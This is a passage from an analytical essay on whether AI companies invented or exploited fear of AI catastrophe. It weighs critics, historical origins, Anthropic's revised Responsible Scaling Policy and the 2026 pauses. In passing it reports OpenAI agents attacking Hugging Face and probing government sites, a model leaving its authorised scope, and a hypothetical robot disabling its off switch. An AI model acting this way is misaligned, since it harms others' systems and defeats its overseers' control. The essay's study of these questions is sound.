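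The number of teams is also fixed from the start, so the model does not explain why anyone would enter the race. It assumes that every team considers disaster equally bad, so no team is reckless by temperament. The model therefore cannot be used to test Legg's hope that a careful newcomer would improve on careless incumbents, but it does show that teams can race towards a disaster they all dread.

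### Caused, hastened or shaped

The counter-charge that concern about AI risk helped start the race can mean that without that concern there would have been no race, that the race would have started later, or that other companies would be leading it. Different evidence is relevant to each claim.

The history of deep learning is evidence against the first meaning, because several of the field's main projects did not depend on anyone fearing extinction. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network trained on two graphics processors. Google had started its deep learning project, Google Brain, the year before. One of its founders, Andrew Ng, later dismissed the fear of AI. Facebook opened a laboratory in 2013 under Yann LeCun, another sceptic. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind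 today's language models.

The computation used to train AI was also growing quickly. Danny Hernandez, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, helped to show that the amount used in the largest training runs grew tenfold a year between 2012 and 2017, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. That is a 100,000-fold increase over five years. The trend partly reflects the work of labs worried about AI risk, because one of the largest runs by 2017 was DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play the board game Go. But the trend started without those labs, and cheaper chips and larger budgets would have kept it going.

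The founders of Mistral and DeepSeek had no known history of worrying about AI risk, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the race would have started without such worry. Both companies started in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown investors what was possible. They may have joined a race that would have begun later without OpenAI.

Risk concern therefore probably did not cause the race in the strict sense. Large companies had the researchers, the computers and a commercial reason to build more general AI. But for some years they might have lacked the explicit aim of building AGI, which few respectable researchers would admit to in 2010.

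It is more likely that concern about risk hastened the race. DeepMind was openly pursuing AGI before deep learning had succeeded, OpenAI bet early on ever larger language models, and the release of ChatGPT forced Google to respond. Each of these could have sped up the field, and new investment after ChatGPT accelerated research as well as sales. Google already had an unreleased chatbot in 2021, which suggests that the two companies differed little in ability at the time and more in their willingness to release. Nobody can rerun the period without the Singularity Institute, so any claim that the people worried about risk brought AGI forward by a particular number of years is a guess.

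The evidence best supports the claim that concern about risk shaped who leads the race. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who had discussed the danger before they started, and without the warnings at least OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not exist in their present form. Some people in the AI safety community count this as a success. They argue that AGI would otherwise have come from finance or from large technology companies with no interest in the danger, and that worried leaders are at least more likely to hire safety researchers and listen to them.

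But leaders who worry about AI risk also have more reason to distrust each other. Someone who expects AI to be an ordinary product has no reason to think a competitor's success would be a catastrophe. Musk expected AI to be far more than that and feared DeepMind, and two of his OpenAI co-founders came to fear him. In the 2013 model's terms, taking AGI seriously makes a team more anxious to avoid a disaster, but it can also raise *e*, the enmity between teams.

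## Rival uses of the history, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Critics asked why chief executives would warn that their own products might kill everyone. People who had worried about this for years replied by citing dates to show that the concern was older than the companies.

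### The charge in its makers' words

In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told The Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with free, open-source AI, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he thought this fear could lead governments to require licences for AI, which he called a "massively, colossally dumb" idea that would crush innovation. *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (Business Insider, 2023) reported that Yann LeCun of Meta also attacked the people who called AI an extinction threat.

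Ng probably meant by "creating fear" that AI companies were spreading the extinction story, not that they had made it up. He had belonged to the AAAI panel of 2009, whose members discussed warnings from outside the field, and he made his joke about overpopulation on Mars months before OpenAI existed. He therefore knew the fear was older than most of the companies he was accusing. The three motives he named in October 2026 concern how companies use the story. NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) lists them as publicity, money from investors, and rules that would block free rival models.

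David Sacks aimed his October 2025 accusation at Anthropic alone. Replying to a post by Jack Clark, one of its founders, he blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei also rebutted it, and the investor Reid Hoffman sided with Anthropic (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks was complaining about lobbying in 2025, so citing a text from 1960 does not answer him.

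In April 2026 Kayser-Bril, of the research group AlgorithmWatch, compared AI companies with the tobacco industry. Cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in 1953 and decided to respond to evidence of harm by calling for more research. AI executives, he argues, instead draw attention to future catastrophes, which makes present harms look small. He cites an American list of AI risks from 2016 and a European one from 2021, both official, neither of which mentions the collapse of society. By September 2023 European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was repeating the extinction statement in a speech.

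These documents are good evidence that the fear reached European policy in 2023, but they don't show why executives had expressed it. Kayser-Bril also points out that the nuclear industry always played down the danger of catastrophe, which he takes as a sign of how new the AI companies' strategy is. But if talk of catastrophe protects an industry so well, it is strange that no earlier industry tried it. The simpler explanation is that several AI executives already had the fear before they had companies.

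After Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, critics on the left and right attacked tech leaders' warnings of AI catastrophe. Marx's *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) argued that predictions of disaster generate press coverage and impress investors. Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) objected that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons. On the right, Townhall's *Panic-Induced AI Regulations Are Backfiring* (2026) likened Amodei to the showman P. T. Barnum and suggested that he wants regulation because he is better placed than any newcomer to shape it.

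Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, put the chance of an AI doomsday at zero. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) takes its title from his comment about the people giving warnings. A month later he called such warnings "cheap", according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia boss criticises 'cheap' AI doomsday warnings* (2026), and "made up", according to NDTV Profit.

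Two critics accept that the speakers are sincere. One of them, Richard Seymour, writing in Jacobin, uses the word *criti-hype*, which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and his colleague Evan Hubinger spoke in good faith, but he describes Hubinger's statement as one that Anthropic had approved. If companies do approve the warnings that suit them, the warnings that reach the public can favor the companies' interests without anyone lying. Coxon's posts fit this explanation less well, since he attacked Anthropic as he left.

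Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", because only an extremely powerful technology could justify so much investment. He has also studied more than seventy television advertisements for AI and found themes including entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The advertisements he describes offer help with book clubs and fan letters. If fear of extinction sells AI, it probably sells it more to investors than to the people who watch these advertisements.

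| Critic | View of where the story came from | Nearest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ng, 2023 and 2026 | Companies are "creating" the fear, though he had met it much earlier | Instrument, in the language of invention |
| Sacks, 2025 | No origin given; he accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" | Instrument |
| Kayser-Bril, 2026 | Executives saw the power of the narrative and pushed it | Instrument |
| Huang, 2026 | The warnings are "made up" | Between invention and instrument |
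| Seymour, 2026 | Sincere people have said such things for years, following Bostrom | Selection |
| Serazio, 2026 | Similar warnings came in March 2023, before much of the investment | Selection |
| Townhall, 2026 | Amodei has long been an alarmist | Instrument |

Among these prominent critics, Huang's "made up" and President Trump's "hoax" come closest to the invention claim, but both men were denying that the danger is real, and neither said who described it first. The full claim seems to be mostly a popular belief, although the evidence for this is informal. People who have worried about AI for years complain of hearing it from strangers, and Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* reports that "many suspect" the forecasts are cynical advertisements for AI's power before the companies sell shares. People who suspect this may still know that the forecasts are old.

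### Answers from people who were there

Katja Grace answers the invention claim in unusual detail, because she was among the people who worried about AI before DeepMind existed. In 2008, as a recent graduate looking for the best use of her life, she tried to contact Eliezer Yudkowsky to ask him to explain more clearly why his plan was good. She met a few people in the San Francisco Bay Area who shared his concern, and one of them urged her to put AI ahead of climate change. She was still unconvinced in 2009, when she stayed with them for a few months and argued about it. She recalls about twenty of them in the South Bay, plus many more who commented on their blogs.

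Grace worked at MIRI and in 2014 co-founded AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI. One of her first projects was to look for past cases of people dealing with a danger early. She chose the physicist Leo Szilard and the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. Most people around her thought the risks from AI were at least a decade away, and they disagreed about whether this made preparation futile. In 2016 she led a survey of AI researchers, and the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

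Grace is recalling her own life and has friends on one side of the dispute, but public records confirm the main dates, and the small numbers are believable because they are unflattering. A movement with about twenty local members would have been a poor choice for anyone who wanted to promote a product. Her experience refutes the claim that AI companies invented the concern, though it has less bearing on what they did with the idea once they had money.

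Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* is mainly about the executives and about experts outside the companies. He points out that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, both warn of catastrophe, while LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, isn't worried. He also mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander overstates his case when he writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. As he himself notes, Hinton worked for Google until 2023, though Hinton resigned before he began to campaign.

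Alexander also retells a story from *The New Yorker* about OpenAI in 2017. Amodei had hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise the company on policy and ethics. Hedley presented a plan to avert a "catastrophic" arms race through a coalition of labs, which might eventually work with an international body like NATO. By Hedley's account, Greg Brockman kept coming back to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. This is one participant's memory of a quarrel, but it suggests that fear of AI sometimes got in the way of business at the lab, and it gives some outside support to Amodei's claim that he cared about cooperation long before he ran a company.

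The Townhall columnist draws the opposite conclusion from Amodei's past. He reports that Amodei was also "on the doomer train" about Y2K, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, and argues that this is a reason to distrust Amodei's forecasts. If the report is true, it may count against Amodei's judgement. But it is hard to reconcile with the columnist's other accusation, that the warnings are self-promotion, because Amodei had no AI company to promote in 1999.

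### Executives who play the danger down

In December 2024 the journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter tested the claim that fear of extinction helps AI companies. If it did, the richest technology companies should be spreading that fear, so the journalist collected what their leaders had said. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and Elon Musk was the only current head of one to have said explicitly that AI poses an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped", and Huang had compared AI with a microwave oven.

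Mark Zuckerberg seems to have regarded the fear as a commercial threat. According to a book by Cade Metz that the newsletter cites, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. He did not want lawmakers to think that Facebook's push into AI would harm the world.

This comparison is strong evidence against an industry-wide plot, but weaker evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon already had customers and profits, whereas a new lab with neither must give investors a reason to believe in it. A reader of the essay made roughly this objection. He thought Sam Altman had behaved like someone who talked up extinction to get funding and dropped the subject when safety became expensive. The journalist largely agreed that this was possible, and thought OpenAI had gained more than anyone from hype about the danger, but guessed that Altman had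 believed his own warnings in 2015.

Altman changed his emphasis. In June 2015 he said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". In November 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct". Amodei published a long essay in October 2024 about how good a world with AI could be. The journalist's explanation was that investors, lawyers and regulators make executives more cautious as their companies grow.

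That explanation does not easily account for 2026, when the warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI grew louder again although both companies were larger than ever. Serazio links the new warnings to the companies' plans to sell shares to the public. The other obvious explanation is that the danger became more visible after OpenAI's agents attacked the code-hosting company Hugging Face in July. The share plans and the attack came within a few months of each other, so the timing does not show which explanation is right.

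The critics have interests too. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if governments slowed AI down, Ng has founded AI businesses, and Sacks is a venture capitalist. Their reassurances are open to the same suspicion that they direct at Amodei's warnings.

### Does the old fear crowd out present harms?

The distraction version of the charge needs evidence about attention as well as origins. Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, examines this version in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He uses "AI ethics" to mean work on present harms such as biased software and loss of privacy, and "AI safety" to mean work on the risk that AI takes over.

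Häggström expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet. Instead he found that such demands came overwhelmingly from the ethics camp. They assume that attention is a fixed quantity, so that every article about extinction replaces one about discrimination. But interest in one danger can also make people more interested in AI's effects generally. He cites two preliminary tests:

- Grunewald looked at several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics after the open letters of spring 2023. They rose substantially during the rest of the year.
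- Friedrich ran an experiment in which people who had first encountered concerns about AI safety showed more support for tackling problems in AI ethics.

The first result is hard to interpret because ChatGPT was increasing interest in every AI topic at the time. The experiment avoids that problem, but it measured opinions, not budgets or laws. Neither result addresses Kayser-Bril's complaint that talk of extinction helped weaken European regulation.

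Häggström thinks the more important question is whether the danger is real. Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the industry, has called it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, money spent on preventing it is wasted even if it takes nothing from other causes. Häggström complains that critics rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments for the danger. Seymour tries to do so in Jacobin, arguing that a language model is a fixed mathematical function with no more goals of its own than a thermostat has, and that the theory wrongly treats a description of the model's behaviour as a cause.

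But a thermostat heats a room without wanting to. Omohundro's chess robot could likewise disable its off switch without an inner life, using only a program that compares plans and carries out the one with the highest score. Seymour's objection would be stronger if he limited it to whether language models work like that robot.

### The TESCREAL genealogy

Other critics accept that the concern is old and think its age makes it worse. In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These are overlapping movements, mostly optimistic about technology and concerned with the far future. Longtermists, for example, stress how much our actions could affect the vast number of people who may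 live later.

According to Häggström, Gebru and Torres connect these movements with eugenics, racism and Christian ideas about the end of the world. Torres also argues that the people racing to build AGI and the people calling for a slowdown have the same roots, and that the second group cannot be trusted because its members will join the race as soon as they think they have solved alignment. Torres regards superintelligence as a Western and colonial project that could bring nothing good.

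Some of this ancestry is documented. Yudkowsky's email list for Singularitarians grew out of the Extropians list, and Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks appeared in a journal that had been called the *Journal of Transhumanism*. The link to eugenics is older and runs through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word *transhumanism* in the 1950s and served as a president of the British Eugenics Society.

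But this is the history of a community, and some of the community's arguments came from outside it. Norbert Wiener described the problem of giving a machine a badly stated purpose in 1960, before most of the seven movements existed. Someone who rejected all seven could still learn about this central problem from his paper.

The usual reply to Gebru and Torres is that an argument's origins do not refute it. Huxley's politics, for example, have no bearing on whether a machine with a simple goal would resist being switched off. Häggström calls their method "grievance archaeology" and accuses them of cutting a quotation from Hinton unfairly. Hinton had said that machines replacing humanity was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added that those harms were happening now and that people needed to confront them urgently. According to Häggström, Gebru and Torres left out the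 addition, which made Hinton seem not to care about those harms.

Häggström's own essay has a similar weakness. He suggests that some AI ethicists dismiss extinction risk because they see politics as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and so struggle to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone. He labels this speculation, but he too is explaining away an opinion by pointing to where it came from.

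Ancestry matters more to Torres's prediction about whom to trust, because that is a claim about people's aims. Häggström concedes that the prediction has some merit. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement and kept racing, and until about 2022 people in AI safety hardly dared to propose a slowdown. MIRI, which calls for a halt to AI development until alignment is solved, might well accept superintelligence afterwards. Torres has therefore identified a real difference between wanting to delay the project and wanting to give it up. But the history of eugenics can't settle whether an aligned superintelligence would be a disaster, because that is a dispute about values.

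Grouping people by intellectual ancestry can also hide their disagreements. In a review of the research on AI and existential risk, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) trace Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel and the investor Marc Andreessen to the longtermist movement. They write that Thiel's and Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy. But Häggström classes Andreessen as an accelerationist, someone who fears that excessive caution will hold AI back, and the Obsolete Newsletter lists Vance among the politicians who have repeated a version of the capture charge. Grouping these men with Yudkowsky therefore doesn't show which of them would support a pause.

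### Two reviews of the research

Bareis and his colleagues also studied how academics argue about the danger. In September 2024 they searched two databases of scholarly journals, found 233 entries and kept 81 papers. They concluded that many made bold claims with little support, treated machines as if they were people, and ignored the power of large technology companies. One paper, for example, predicted that AI would develop motives as it became aware of its "own mortality".

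That criticism of the paper is fair, but Omohundro's argument doesn't require a machine to be aware of anything. The review covered only journal articles, so it left out the books and online essays where Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed much of their case. Bareis and colleagues note that such publications dominate the debate. Their results are better evidence about the later academic literature than about the original arguments.

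*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) gives the field a different history, presenting AI safety as a continuation of the work that made aircraft, medicines and computer networks safer. The largest group of the 383 papers it reviewed dealt with noisy data and unusual cases that confuse a program. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge the field's ties to rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, but worry that equating safety with preventing extinction drives away researchers who do not share those views and makes other people resist sensible precautions.

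This result is partly due to their method. They searched for papers on AI or machine learning that used words such as "safe", "robust" and "align", and engineers have long used "robust" for any program that copes with bad data. They also left out online forums such as LessWrong, where people worried about extinction did much of their arguing. So the two histories belong to two groups that came to use the same name. The groups overlap in papers such as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016). Amodei, who co-wrote it, had debated the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013.

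## What an independent origin can show about present use

People who give the historical reply usually put it in a sentence or two about dates. As an answer to the whole capture charge, it needs six steps:

1. People with no AI product argued that AI could cause human extinction before any frontier lab existed.
2. The labs therefore did not invent the argument.
3. Some founders of the labs accepted it before they had a company.
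4. Those founders therefore mean what they say when they warn about AI now.
5. Their warnings, and the rules they propose, are therefore not a way to win investors or hold back rivals.
6. The public should therefore believe the warnings.

Wiener, Good, Bostrom and Omohundro all published before DeepMind existed, so the AI companies did not invent the concern, whatever they have done since. Some founders were also worried early on. Legg's 2008 comments and Amodei's part in a 2011 conversation about the Singularity Institute make it more likely that both men were sincere when they started their companies. The evidence for Altman is weaker, since he may have wanted to build AGI before he warned about it.

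The reply is less convincing when it moves from what founders once believed to what their companies do now. In a 2015 email, Altman promised that his planned lab would support all regulation. In 2024 OpenAI, like Google and Meta, opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules. OpenAI may have had good objections to the bill, but nobody could have predicted its position from Altman's email. After the Musk trial, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that it was another example of "the corrupting influence of large piles of money".

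A founder who has kept his beliefs can still profit from what he proposes. A surgeon may sincerely recommend an operation and also earn money from it, which is why patients ask for a second opinion. Karpf treats Amodei this way, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, had just had two profitable quarters and was about to sell shares. Sincere people can also be wrong, so a founder's sincerity would not prove that the danger is real even if he had nothing to gain.

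### Judging a claim by its origin

The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of treating a claim as true or false because of where it came from. An umbrella seller may profit from forecasting rain, but that doesn't make the forecast wrong. Critics commit the fallacy when they argue that AI cannot threaten humanity because AI companies gain from saying it can. It is also a fallacy to argue that the threat must be real, or that a company's lobbying must be honest, because a charity and some academics had the idea first.

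The origin of a claim matters when people have to take the speaker's word for it. Anyone can check Omohundro's reasoning about the chess robot without knowing who he was or who paid him. But outsiders can't check what a company reports about a model that only its own staff have used, so they have to decide how far to trust the company.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) gave two reasons for a slowdown. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The evidence for this comes largely from the companies themselves. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the attack, so readers don't have to rely on Amodei's account of it. But his further claim, that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might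 take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), rests on his own judgement. However independent Wiener was, his 1960 paper can't confirm any of this.

### How much a warning is worth

A simple calculation shows why a speaker's interests matter, and how much. It starts with the odds that the danger is real, and updates them when somebody gives a warning:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real / chance of a warning if it is not)

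Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that a company that profits from warnings would give one with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.7 if it were not. Its warning multiplies the odds that the danger is real by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. A speaker with nothing to gain is more reluctant, and would warn with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not, so that speaker's warning multiplies the odds by 6.

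| Speaker | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it is not | Odds multiplied by | A 10% chance of danger becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that profits from warning | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 12.5% |
| Person with nothing to gain | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 40% |
| Member of a nonprofit, half of whom joined as believers | 0.8 | 0.55 | 1.5 | 14% |

The last row shows the effect of self-selection. People seldom join a group that warns about AI unless they already think AI is dangerous, so the staff of the early nonprofits don't belong in the second row, even though they had no AI product on sale. Suppose half the members joined for that reason and would warn whatever the facts were, while the other half are like the person with nothing to gain. A member picked at random then warns with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the danger is real, and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 if it is not. The multiplier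 falls from 6 to about 1.5, barely higher than the company's. If every member joined as a believer, it falls to 1, and a warning from the group is no evidence of danger.

This is a problem for the historical reply, because its best evidence comes from people who organised their lives around the danger. People who initially resisted the argument are more informative. Katja Grace was unconvinced when she came to California in 2009, and Holden Karnofsky advised donors against the Singularity Institute before he changed his mind. But both had spent a lot of time among believers.

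The calculation depends on whether a speaker's warnings respond to the facts, and honesty doesn't guarantee that. A sincere person who would warn in any circumstances has a multiplier of 1. Knowing what would make Amodei worry more or less is therefore more useful than knowing that he has worried since 2011. He gave some sign of this in his September essay, where he wrote that the calls for a pause in 2023 had "made little sense" because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much. He compared studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because current models are worth studying. But Anthropic's market position also improved between 2023 and 2026, so his change of mind followed both the evidence and the company's interests.

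A company's interest in warning people weakens its warning as evidence of danger but doesn't cancel it. The company's multiplier in the example is low but still above 1, so its warning should make a listener slightly more worried, and a critic would be wrong to treat it as a sign that AI is safe. Reassurance from interested parties is weakened in the same way. If a chip maker would call the fears exaggerated with probability 0.9 when they are exaggerated and 0.7 when they aren't, its statement divides the odds of danger by only about 1.3.

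### How belief and advantage fit together

In *Dario’s Treebeard Problem*, the newsletter writer saanyaojha believes that Amodei is earnest and that Anthropic benefits when people see AI as too dangerous for two people in a garage. The writer concludes that sincerity and self-interest can coexist. This can happen in several ways within one company.

Anthropic deliberately uses its concern about safety as a competitive advantage, and Amodei is open about this. He explained in November 2026 that many recruits join because of a responsible practice the company is known for. He asks them to tell the employers they turned down, and finds that those employers then take more interest in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top". It works only if a reputation for safety brings Anthropic staff and customers. The strategy may well spread good practices, but it favours those that job candidates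 can see and admire over dull ones they never hear about.

People in a large company may also write or use the same alarming report for different reasons, even if they all believe it. A researcher may write it because its findings frighten her. A colleague in marketing may choose it to accompany a product launch, and a lobbyist may cite it to argue for a licence that rivals would struggle to get.

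Companies also describe the same fact differently to different audiences. In late 2026 Anthropic delayed the *pretraining* of its next model, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October listed the delay among the risks to investors. On 30 November, after the shares had begun trading, Amodei presented the delay to the public as an example of responsible development, and both descriptions may be accurate.

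Selection can change what the public hears even if nobody distorts the truth or changes their mind. Suppose 100 employees of a lab fear AI. Sixty want the government to set rules for all companies, and forty want their own employer to stop building it. The employer encourages the sixty to write and give talks, and the forty gradually resign. After a few years, nearly all the warnings from inside the lab come from people who want rules for every company.

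In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI's capabilities might soon grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, and said that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask their own employers to do anything. The selection claim would predict this, but there may be a simpler reason. The competitive pressure is real, and a modest request attracts more signatures, as it had after the Puerto Rico conference.

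Harsher complaints have come from people who were leaving. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reported that Jon Benton, who left Anthropic shortly before Jacob Coxon did, accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety". Two resignations don't establish a pattern. The press covered both, so any filter inside the company did not keep these complaints from the public.

### The withdrawn pledge

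A company's actions are evidence of its motives only if fear of AI would lead it to act differently than self-interest would. Either motive would lead a lab to publish a promise that requires little of it. A lab that makes a large sacrifice, which rivals do not copy and outsiders can check, is much more likely to be acting from fear. Anthropic's best-known promise seemed to require such a sacrifice until the company withdrew it.

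Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced this commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

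An appendix sets out when Anthropic will still delay a highly capable model:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If all the competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
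- If one competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

The appendix doesn't promise a delay in the most worrying case, where several companies are close together and some are careless, because Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Legg gave much the same reason in 2008 for trying to build AGI first. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an executive's blunter remark to *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

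This is strong evidence for the instrument claim. Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before anything had tested it. Competition was also no surprise, since Anthropic had rivals in 2023 and a promise to stop only matters if somebody else might keep going.

The way Anthropic withdrew the promise, however, suggests that it cared about more than its image. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the protections would be very hard for one company to achieve. It cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable national spy agencies is "currently not possible". Anthropic had left the requirements for its higher safety levels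 largely undefined, so it could have made them easy to meet and kept the promise on paper. A company that cared only about its image would have found that option attractive, but Anthropic wrote that it had rejected it because it would undermine the spirit of the policy.

The new policy also requires a public report on risks every three to six months, and outside review in some cases. These requirements make Anthropic's decisions easier to criticise, but they don't oblige it to stop. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has the appendix on competitors.

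### Pauses and delays

OpenAI paused training of its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. It paused training again in late September, this time of its latest models, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

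These decisions are hard to explain if OpenAI thinks the dangers of its models are fiction, because a delayed model earns nothing. But they don't show that anyone there fears extinction. OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems, which gave OpenAI ordinary reasons to stop, such as lawsuits and angry customers.

Altman also said in September that it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to sell shares to the public that year, given the concerns about safety. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that OpenAI's finance chief had told staff a month earlier that a listing could come as early as 2027. Altman may therefore have given up little that the company had planned.

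Anthropic's pretraining delay is better evidence because it didn't depend on rivals doing the same. The company moved the start from November 2026 to January 2027 to protect the model's *weights* (the learned numbers needed to copy it) and to improve alignment. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay and that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. If the rivals were that close, the delay seems to go further than the February policy required.

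Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees to safety and related work, on top of dozens it had already moved. The company will try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making later models more capable.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The company also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. It released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so customers noticed no delay. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is hard to interpret.

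The prospectus partly answers this objection. False statements to investors carry legal penalties, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. Its motive remains uncertain, because stolen weights would be a commercial disaster as well as a danger to the public, and a company about to raise money has a strong reason to protect its main asset. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November, and its smaller research projects continued during the delay.

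An earlier delay set Anthropic back further and attracted less attention. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June, and that Amodei mentioned months later that this had probably used up a large part of the company's lead. A company that delays a product for publicity would normally announce the delay at the time.

### A slowdown for everyone

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Their governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

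Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman also promised to admit evaluators. Demis Hassabis called the direction correct and mentioned his own plan for an industry standards body. Musk wrote "Dario is right", though Anthropic was a major customer of his data centres at the time.

The endorsements are weak evidence of fear because a joint slowdown harms each company far less than stopping alone. No company falls behind the others, and each saves some of the money it would have spent on its next model. Amodei presented coordination as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The leading company benefits most because a joint slowdown preserves its lead. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name", partly because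 Amodei wanted an exemption from competition law.

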